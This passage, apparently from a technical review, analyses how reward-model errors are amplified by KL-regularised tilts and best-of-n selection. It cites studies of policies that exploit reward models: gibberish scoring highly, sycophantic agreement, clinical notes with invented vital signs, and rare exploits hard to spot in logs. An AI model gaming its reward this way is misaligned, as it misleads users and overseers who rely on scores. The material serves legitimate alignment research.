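Both teams use exponential tilts. Mroueh notes that maximizing reward under a KL limit gives the same formula as maximizing it with a KL penalty, with β set to meet the limit exactly. Noise widens the spread of the scores, so a given limit requires a larger β, which weakens the tilt towards both true value and error.

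In practice the budget is often the better description. Kwa and colleagues mention that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on the divergence the model reached, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

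Rescaling the rewards to unit variance can unintentionally turn a fixed β into a fixed divergence budget. A Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1 gives a divergence of 1/(2β²), however much of its variance is noise. At β = 1 that is 0.5 nats, so the reward model with σe = 2 before rescaling would again yield a true gain of only 0.45.

### How realistic independence is

Reward-model errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, because both depend on the same features of the text. Length is the best-known example. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI responses of any text feature it measured, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the response's position. Reward models also respond to length. When *One Bias After Another* (2026) corrected a Llama-based reward model for length, the corrections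 stayed below 10% for short responses but reached 20% for long ones.

Suppose that each unit of length adds a to the true value and b to the score, and that everything else is independent. The error then contains (b − a) times the length, and

Cov(v, e) = a·(b − a)·Var(length)

A reward model's errors rise with quality when it gives too much credit for a helpful feature, and fall with quality when it rewards a harmful one.

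Correcting for one feature does not make the remaining error independent. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that features such as length and confidence are partly informative about quality and correlated with each other. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty, its responses became shorter but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level.

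Choi and colleagues used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories to predict the gains from tilts of up to 0.1 nats. Their method, which estimates the covariance from the ratings, predicted gains on held-out items better than a formula that assumes error is uncorrelated with quality. This is only modest evidence against independence, because their measure of quality is itself an average of noisy ratings. Noise in that average produces a correlation with the error even when the raters' mistakes have nothing to do with quality.

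For Gaussian v and e, correlation changes the size of the gain and sometimes its sign. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the regressional slope to this case. With c = Cov(v, e), it becomes (σv² + c)/(σv² + σe² + 2c) at high scores. The true gain under the tilt is t·(σv² + c). For σv = 1 and σe = 2:

| Correlation of v and e | True gain at β = 1 | KL at β = 1 (nats) | True gain at KL = 0.5 |
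|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.35 |

The gain can be negative only if the errors vary more than true value does. The covariance of jointly Gaussian v and r is the same at every tilt strength, so a negative gain means true value falls from the start, and Gaussian errors of this kind cannot make it rise and then fall.

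The results for independent noise can also fail when the error is merely uncorrelated with true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true value is a standard Gaussian and the reward model scores every output correctly except those with true value between −1 and 1, where the error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every true value, but only outputs in that middle range can be overrated. At β = 1, the tilt gives an average true value of 0.46, compared with 1 for a perfect reward model. Halving β raises the average only to 0.49, compared with 2 for a perfect reward model.

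The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. Light-tailed independent error cannot lower true value, so they think dependence between error and quality probably explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues also allow that the earlier reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors.

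## How the tail of the error distribution decides the outcome

The factorization for independent noise holds only if Z_e, the average of exp(e/β) under the base model, is finite. Whether it is finite depends on the upper tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly overratings become rarer as they get larger.

### Bounded, Gaussian and exponential errors

If the reward model never overrates an output by more than B, then exp(e/β) never exceeds exp(B/β), so Z_e is finite at every β and the average error after the tilt is at most B. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, but their density falls like exp(−e²/(2s²)), which at any β eventually falls faster than exp(e/β) grows. The average error after the tilt is then s²/β, which grows without limit as β goes to zero.

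Exponential errors are the borderline case. An exponential error with mean 1 has density exp(−e) for e ≥ 0, and multiplying this by exp(e/β) gives exp(−(1 − 1/β)·e). For β above 1, the product normalizes to another exponential density, with mean 1/(1 − 1/β).

| β | Average error after the tilt | KL from the error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.6 |
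| 1 | infinite | no tilted distribution |

At β = 1, the weight grows exactly as fast as the density decays, so Z_e is infinite and the weights no longer define a probability distribution. For an exponential error with mean μ, this happens at β = μ.

### Heavy tails

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every β, exp(x/β)·P(e > x) grows without limit as x increases. Outputs with errors above x contribute at least exp(x/β)·P(e > x) to Z_e, so a heavy tail makes Z_e infinite at every β. Log-normal distributions and power laws such as P(e > x) = 1/x³ are heavy-tailed.

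A language model with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so the reward model's errors on them have an upper limit and the tilted distribution always exists. Kwa and colleagues call such errors effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range. The tilt can then put nearly all of the probability on the outputs with the largest errors.

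The earlier rule for overrated groups, β = M/ln(1/ε), shows why. In the table, it gives the β at which a group with error x and base probability P(e > x) reaches half the total probability.

| Error x | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Power law, 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | β = 0.19 | β = 1 | β = 1.4 |
| 100 | β = 0.020 | β = 1 | β = 7.2 |
| 1,000 | β = 0.0020 | β = 1 | β = 48 |

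As β falls, moderate Gaussian errors gain weight before extreme ones do. With power-law errors, the largest error in the whole output space dominates first, at a β where smaller errors hardly matter. Raising β does not reliably prevent this, because a larger output space could contain an even larger error that dominates at the higher β.

### High reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy tails also defeat the KL divergence as a safeguard. Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a mean of zero. Choose a level x, and multiply the probabilities of all outputs with rewards above x by a common factor so that they add up to c/x, for some constant c. Then scale down the other outputs to compensate. The outputs above x contribute at least (c/x)·x = c to the average reward, and the contribution of the others goes to zero as x increases. The KL divergence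 from the base model is

(c/x)·ln((c/x)/P(r > x)) + (1 − c/x)·ln((1 − c/x)/P(r ≤ x))

The second term goes to zero as x increases. The first term is at most (c/x)·ln(1/P(r > x)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/P(r > x)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of x, so the first term also goes to zero.

The next table uses c = 10 and a reward that follows the power law 1/x³, with an average of 1.5 under the base model.

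| Level x | Probability above x, before | Probability above x, after | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 |

Any value of c works, so the average reward can be arbitrarily high while the divergence is arbitrarily low. With an exponential tail of mean 1, the same construction gives a divergence of about c nats, however large x is. With a standard Gaussian tail, the divergence is about c·x/2 nats, which increases with x.

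*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that uses sampling. The selector draws n candidates, keeps the best one with probability 1/ln n, and otherwise picks one at random. The divergence stays below 1 nat for every n, but if the reward has the heavy tail P(r > x) = exp(−√x), the average reward rises from about 10 with a thousand candidates to about 17 with a million.

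Kwa and colleagues show that if true value is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits its average, which returns to the base model's level as the divergence goes to zero. So if the errors also make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average reward, almost no divergence, and no more true value than the base model. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof does not assume that error and true value are independent. If true value is heavy-tailed too, a low divergence hardly restricts its average, which could end up very high or very low.

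A companion blog post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that such a policy would be hard to recognize from its outputs, since it almost always behaves like the base model and very rarely produces something with an extreme reward. A commenter objected that training could find this policy only by sampling some of the extreme outputs, whose rewards would stand out in the logs. The post originally called detection impossible but was revised to call it "difficult".

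### Why a KL budget fails when a fixed β does not

These results are consistent with the factorization because it preserves true value only at a given β, and β can change under a divergence budget.

Suppose true value is a standard Gaussian, and the reward model overrates one output in a billion by 1,000, regardless of quality, and scores the rest correctly. At β = 1, nearly every output comes from the overrated group, but true value still rises by 1, as it would with a perfect reward model. The divergence is 21.2 nats, of which 0.5 comes from tilting true value and 20.7 from moving to the rare group. To limit the divergence to 1 nat, a team would have to raise β to about 56, which reduces the gain in true value to 0.018. A perfect reward model would achieve a gain of 1.41 at the same divergence.

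The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes of error, with base probabilities that follow the power law 1/x³.

| Overrated by | Base probability | β at KL = 1 nat | Share of overrated outputs | Average error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one in a thousand | 1.8 | 19% | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| 100 | one in a million | 8.7 | 9% | 9.5 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 56 | 6% | 59 | 0.018 |
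| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 410 | 4% | 425 | 0.0025 |

In each row, the tilt is the policy with the highest average reward for 1 nat. As the errors become more extreme, more of the budget goes to error and the true gain shrinks towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues expect the same outcome when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. They describe a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severe those exploits are. To raise the average reward without raising the divergence, the policy can make its exploits more severe and offset the added divergence with either fewer exploits or lower quality. Once the average reward is large, exploiting less often would reduce it much more than lowering quality would. The argument is informal, and they present its conclusion only as likely. With a fixed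 penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case true value may grow too.

The paper also reports a training run that produced the effect. A reward model's score served as the true value, and the proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The run trained Pythia 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, on this proxy and adjusted the penalty to move the divergence towards a fixed target. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model repeated the word over and over, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The error was artificial, and the paper acknowledges that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result. The failure was also much easier to see than the one in the proof, where nearly all outputs look normal.

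### Keeping only outputs above a threshold

The effect of heavy tails is not specific to KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove a matching pair of results for a simpler procedure, which discards every output with a reward below some threshold and draws at random from the rest. Both results assume that true value and error are independent:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, which power laws and log-normal distributions meet.)
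- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

An output with true value v passes a threshold x if its error exceeds x − v, so the benefit of a strict threshold depends on how much an extra unit of true value raises the chance of passing. For standard Gaussian errors and a threshold of 10, an output with v = 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with v = 0. For exponential errors with mean 1, the ratio is 2.7 at any threshold. For the power law, it is 1.37 at a threshold of 10 and only 1.03 at a threshold of 100. An exponential tilt multiplies an output's weight by exp(1/β) for each extra unit of true value, however large the error is. Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore cancel the benefit of a strict threshold but not that of a tilt at fixed β.

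El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how the average true value changes as the threshold rises. When true value and error are both Gaussian, the average keeps rising. When true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and error is exponential, the average rises and then plateaus. On the plateau, the chance of passing the threshold is proportional to exp(v/β), where v is the true value and β is the mean error, so the average equals what a perfect reward model would produce with a tilt at that β.

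With power-law error and the same spread of true value, the average true value of the outputs that pass rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, its level without selection. During the fall, the better outputs among those that pass tend to have lower scores. This is because an output with low true value needs a larger error to pass, and power-law errors above a higher minimum exceed it by more on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even with a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value, keeping less than the top 14% could already be counterproductive.

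In their numerical results for log-normal error, true value rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case and implies that any second rise is temporary.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. True value kept rising when the error was Gaussian. When the error was log-normal or Student's t (which has power-law tails), true value peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined in five of the six combinations. It declined even though true value varied twice as much as the error.

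### The tails of actual reward models

Most measurements of reward models so far suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 short outputs from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power-law tail from the largest values and should stabilize if such a tail exists. The Llama scores looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The random-sequence scores were more ambiguous, with one outlier and a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result because a chat model is a more realistic base model than random tokens.

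A sample of 16,000 outputs contains little information about errors much rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's outputs, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a divergence of

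0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats

and its average reward would rise by only 0.01·(2.24 − 0.33) ≈ 0.019. (The paper prints a gain of 0.0257, which is the result of adding the two scores instead of subtracting them.) For the same divergence, one could keep only the top-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's outputs. By the M/ln(1/ε) rule, β would have to fall to about 0.0014 before this string outweighed ordinary outputs.

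The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and better searches find much larger errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) optimized nonsense text until a leading reward model gave it an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for good answers and −3.4 for random tokens. Random sampling would have missed these errors. Such errors make a tail heavy only if they are large relative to the log of their rarity, and long strings of nonsense are extremely rare under an ordinary base model.

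More recent measurements on ordinary outputs mostly agree with the Llama result:

- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, plotted a large reward model's scores for 8,192 responses per prompt. The scores were not Gaussian, but in all four examples the longer tail was on the low side.
- *AdaBoN* (2025) reports the same skew for the vast majority of prompts with one pairing of language model and reward model.
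- Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found that scores for 1,024 responses to a prompt formed two roughly normal clusters, with all three reward models they used.
- *BEACON* (2025) describes another reward model's scores as approximately normal, apart from some uninformative low ones.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) is an apparent exception because it uses the word "heavy" differently. It estimates tails for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, finds that they range from light to heavy, and uses these estimates to adapt the selection method to each prompt. Its rewards have a fixed maximum, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum, which is almost the opposite of a few responses having enormous scores.

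All of these studies measured the reward rather than its error. Kwa and colleagues note that a heavy-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out in the reward, but they consider this unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find it more plausible, since a disastrous output with an ordinary score has a very large error. But the tilt would not give that output unusual weight, because the weight depends only on the score.

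Measurements on the base model's outputs may also stop applying once training begins. Zhang, Li and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a language model, with a KL penalty, to find token strings that exploit a reward model, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. A second reward model's score for the decoded text first rose and then fell.

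They also made a light-tailed reward heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so best-of-n would still pick the same ones. But in training with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew.

Heavy tails may be more common outside today's reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives examples of agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator to get values thousands of times larger than normal, agents rewarded in money, and raters whom a model could persuade to write down an extremely high number.

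### Light tails with dependent error

Light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier example, in which the reward model makes errors only on outputs with true value between −1 and 1. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states. Nearly all of these outputs come from the range with errors, and those near the top of that range need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. The example still supports their point, because with independent light-tailed errors the average would have grown without limit.

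Moving the misrated range to between −3 and −1 makes the outcome much worse. The errors are still light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but now only poor outputs can be overrated. At β = 1, the tilt raises the average true value from 0 to 0.70. At β = 0.5, the average is −0.63, below the base model's 0, and it approaches −1 as β goes to zero.

Heavy tails can also do more harm when the error depends on the true value. When heavy-tailed error is independent of the true value, the worst outcome in the threshold results is that the average true value returns to the base model's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse outputs. With this error, the average true value falls without limit as the threshold rises.

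Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which true value is exponentially distributed, with a minimum of zero, and low-value outputs tend to have larger errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls to zero, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, their formula gives an average of about 0.01 if the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x², and 0.001 if it falls like 1/x³. With the lighter tail, an output needs a lower true value to have a good chance of a given large error, so tail weight alone does not determine how much damage an error does.

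Kwa and colleagues think the fall in true value that Gao and colleagues measured is probably explained by dependence between error and true value. This dependence might arise because outputs found by optimizing a policy for high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. They propose looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that overrated outputs would be no worse than others. In the comments on their blog post, one of them expects real errors to be both heavy-tailed and dependent on true value, in which case the result depends mostly on "how good extremely high error outcomes are".

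## When the highest scores go to poor outputs

When the outputs that the reward model overrates are worse than the others, a stronger tilt can lower true value while the score keeps rising. If those outputs are no worse, amplifying the errors does not reduce true value at a fixed β.

### The condition for decline

As the tilt strength t = 1/β increases, the average true value changes at the rate

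Var_t(v) + Cov_t(v, e)

where both terms describe the tilted distribution. True value falls only when the covariance is negative and outweighs the variance. Dividing the sum by the variance gives an equivalent condition: in a straight-line fit of error against true value, the slope must be below −1. In other words, when one output is worse than another by 1, the reward model must on average overrate it by more than 1 extra. Worse outputs then tend to have higher scores.

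A milder negative covariance only slows the improvement. In the regressional case, where the noise is independent, the covariance stays at zero. In the extremal case, it changes as the tilt moves the outputs, so it can be negligible in the base model and strongly negative at a smaller β. *Embedded Agency* warns that weak optimization may give no sign of the coming breakdown.

True value can start to fall long before it drops below the base model's level. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the total change in the average of any bounded quantity. Applied to true value, it is

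E_t[v] − E₀[v] = Cov₀(v, exp(r/β)) / Z

The tilted model's average true value is E₀[v·exp(r/β)]/Z, and subtracting the base model's average, E₀[v], leaves the covariance between v and the weight exp(r/β)/Z under the base model. The tilted model is worse than the base model exactly when this covariance is negative. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score r, a few of the highest-scoring outputs can determine the covariance's sign.

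### One bad output in 100,000

Suppose the true values of ordinary outputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. But one output in 100,000 has a true value of −3 and a score of 8, an error of 11. In the base model, score and true value have a correlation of 0.999, and a sample of 10,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones.

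| β | Share of bad outputs | Average score | Average true value | Var_t(v) | Cov_t(v, e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.01 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.12 | 0.93 | 1.26 | −0.77 |
| 0.91 | 3.5% | 1.34 | 0.96 | 1.53 | −1.51 |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 1.87 | 0.86 | 2.41 | −3.89 |
| 2/3 | 35% | 3.75 | −0.06 | 5.23 | −11.20 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 7.54 | −2.62 | 1.85 | −3.90 |

True value peaks near β = 0.91, where the last two columns almost cancel. As β decreases further, true value falls, dropping below the base model's average of 0 just before β reaches 2/3. The score improves steadily throughout, so someone watching only the score would miss the decline.

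The turning point comes when bad outputs are still uncommon. If p is their share, the rate of change works out to

(1 − p) · [1 − p·(3 + t)·(8 − t)]

The 1 in the brackets is the variance of true value among ordinary outputs, and t is their average true value under the tilt. A bad output's true value is 3 + t below that average, and its score is 8 − t above the ordinary average. Near the peak these gaps are 4.1 and 6.9, so average true value starts to fall once p exceeds 1/(4.1 × 6.9), or about 3.5%. When 3.5% of outputs are bad, a spot check of 20 would include no bad ones about half the time.

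The tilt depends only on the scores, so the shares in the table would be the same even if the rare outputs were good. If their true value were 3 instead of −3, they would raise the average at β = 0.5 to 2.9, compared with 2.0 for a perfect reward model.

Taken literally, the Gaussian assumption also implies a recovery at very small β. Below about 0.07, ordinary outputs with scores far above 8 would outweigh the bad ones. But these outputs would have to be about 14 standard deviations better than average, and a real language model is unlikely to produce any.

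### A rule that stops working

True value can also fall without any rare group of bad outputs. Gao and colleagues illustrate extremal Goodhart with a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers, although longer answers are better only up to a certain length.

Suppose a reply's length x, measured in standard deviations from the base model's average, is Gaussian. The reward model scores a reply by its length alone, so r = x. The true value is v = x − x²/4, which rises with length up to x = 2 and falls beyond it. The error, r − v, is x²/4. A tilt of strength t moves the average length to t and changes the average true value by t − t²/4.

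| β | Average length | Chance that the longer of two replies is better | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 8% | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.2% | 0 |

On pairs of replies from the base model, this reward model picks the better one 99.8% of the time. By β = 1/2 it does no better than chance, and tilting further makes the replies worse. The covariance between error and true value is slightly positive at β = 1, because longer replies are still both better and more overrated. By β = 1/3 it has fallen to −0.88, which outweighs the true value's variance of 0.38.

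Responses do get longer under optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes responses that grow longer over rounds of training and score higher without becoming more helpful or accurate. Lamparth and colleagues point to similar growth when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks. In one case, 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of them.

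Removing length from the reward also has a drawback, since some questions need long answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which two such corrections made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

### Agreement and invented measurements

Reward models can also favour sycophancy, meaning endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As they chose the top-scored response from more samples, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased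 on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the effect nearly disappears when the base model is confident enough that it rarely agrees with the user. This holds for a weak tilt, but a strong one can make even rare agreement common. In the trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the exact tilt raised the error rate from about 3% to 6% at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.5 and 90% at β = 0.125. True value did not rise at first in this experiment, because the judge's preference for agreement lowered accuracy from the start.

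One of their clinical notes came from a consultation in which the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The generated note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and other specific figures. The reward model, which checked notes for completeness, gave this one 18 points out of 18. A stronger model, used as the reference, rated its quality at 0.5 out of 1 and counted six invented measurements and twelve unsupported claims.

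The next table follows training against the judge that they had revised using ordinary base-model notes.

| Training updates | Completeness score from the original judge | Quality according to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 |
| 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 |

The early rise in quality is too small to distinguish from chance. The later fall is clearer, and all three training runs ended with lower quality than the untrained model. The completeness score rose at every step.

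### Where ranking errors cost the most

The earlier comparison between ranking errors among better and worse outputs came from *Chasing the Tail*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In its model, the score is a function f of true value that only reshuffles values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. For every such f,

KL = ((1/β − 1)·e^(1/β) + 1)/(e^(1/β) − 1) − ln β − ln(e^(1/β) − 1)

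average true value = ∫ f⁻¹(u)·e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Because the scores are uniform whatever f is, the reweighting factors have the same distribution, and so the KL divergence is the same. The true value of an output with score u is f⁻¹(u), and averaging this over the tilted scores gives the second formula.

At β = 0.05, the divergence is 2.0 nats and the top tenth of scores receives 86% of the probability. A correct ranking gives an average true value of 0.95. Reversing the order within the top tenth lowers the average to 0.92, while reversing the bottom tenth leaves it at 0.95. With the top tenth reversed, the average peaks at about 0.925 near β = 0.04, then declines to 0.90, the lowest true value in the top tenth, as β goes to zero.

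Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward outputs. The theorem supports this, but it assumes uniform scores, which excludes the most damaging errors because no output can score far above the rest. If the reward model moved the worst one in 100,000 outputs to the top of this scale, β would have to fall to about 0.000014 before those outputs made up half of all outputs. In the example where they score 8, they reach half at β = 0.63. Zhang and colleagues defend the uniform scale partly because it makes average true value equal to the win rate against the base model, but an ordinary reward model's scores need not be uniform.

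### Better rubrics at the top

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward that separates excellent responses from good ones improves training. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a response met. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then revised it after seeing two responses that the current rubric rated highly. The responses came from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "good"), a stronger one (Gemini 2.5 Pro, "great") or a pool of 16 leading models ("diverse"). The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, at a KL coefficient of 0.01, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

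The first three results columns give win rates after training. The last two show how accurately the rubric predicts GPT-4.1's preferences between two responses from Qwen3-8B (high-reward pairs) or from the untrained base model (low-reward pairs).

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
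| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The paper counts ties as errors, so an accuracy below 50% does not mean that a rubric was worse than guessing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties.

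The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the best evidence for the theory. The rubric from the great pair was less accurate on low-reward pairs but more accurate on high-reward ones, and training with it gave higher win rates in every domain. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because training with the diverse rubrics gave higher win rates even though those rubrics were less accurate on high-reward pairs.

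GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was a deliberate choice to keep a mismatch between two judges from affecting the comparison, but the win rates therefore measure agreement with one model's taste. Scores also rose on benchmarks with criteria written by experts. The health score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones, and the finance score from 0.269 to 0.302.

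In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubrics or with a single revision peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Models trained with repeated, diverse revisions also declined, but much later.

Training on excellent responses alone did not produce a better reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro responses, and the resulting health win rate was 22.4%, compared with 26.8% for a reward model trained on the base model's own responses. Combining the two datasets raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve the health benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned superficial features from the added examples, and that these features appeal to the judge.

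### Errors that do no harm

Some reward errors are harmless, and a few can help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort reward errors by their effect on policy gradient methods, which adjust a model's weights step by step towards higher-scoring outputs. Their theory covers a single prompt, a simple linear model and exact gradients, with no KL penalty.

They find that errors are usually harmless on outputs that score below the base model's average, unless the output is actually one of the best. The exponential tilt behaves the same way. As the tilt gets stronger, outputs that score below the current average lose probability, and because that average never falls, outputs that start below it keep losing probability.

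For rare outputs, training and the tilt behave differently. In the simplest version of their model, an output's log-weight grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Under the tilt, the log of an output's probability grows with t at the rate r(y) − E_t[r], without the factor π(y). Two equally overrated outputs therefore gain at the same proportional rate, regardless of their probabilities. Under policy gradient, which includes that factor, an output with a probability of 0.001% initially gains a thousand times more slowly than one with a probability of 1%. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs hardly affect training up to a given time. But the probability below which an output counts as sufficiently rare shrinks exponentially as that time increases, so the result gives little assurance about long training runs.

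Reward-model errors can help training when they lower the scores of mediocre outputs. Suppose the best output has a true value of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, policy gradient first concentrates on it and can then stall there for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 lets training go directly to the best output.

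An error like this can help under the tilt too, but only at a fixed β. Suppose the best output has a base probability of 0.1% and the mediocre one 10%. At β = 0.2, correct scores give an average true value of 0.80 and a divergence of 2.3 nats. Underrating the mediocre output raises these to 0.92 and 6.4 nats. But correct scores with a β small enough to give the same 6.4 nats would raise the average to 0.99. No error can beat correct scores at equal divergence, because tilting by true value gives the highest average true value possible for a given divergence.

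Shang and colleagues observed the stalling effect in real training. They asked Qwen3-1.7B for responses that met two constraints, one of which it already met much more often than the other. When each constraint earned half the reward, the model could learn only the easier one, while a reward given only for meeting both allowed it to learn both. Both rewards tended to work well when the two constraints were about equally easy at the start.

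They also used the theory to predict which of 13 reward models would produce the best language model, using another reward model's scores as the true value. Their modified accuracy measure ignores a wrong ranking when every inferior response in the comparison scores below the language model's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable responses did not consistently improve the predictions.

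Even an uncommon error can do damage. Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the clinical-note experiment with an older set of models and an uncorrected judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 22%, and the average reference score fell from 12.4 to 10.3 out of 18.

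## Best-of-n and other selection from a finite pool

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scored of n base-model outputs. It is a common substitute for the exact tilt and takes little compute. It also amplifies reward-model errors, but the size of an error matters only through its effect on the ranking.

### The weight and its cap

Let F(r) be the probability that an output from the base model scores below r, and suppose that no two outputs tie. Best-of-n returns a given output when one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces it, so best-of-n multiplies the output's base probability by

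n·F(r)^(n−1)

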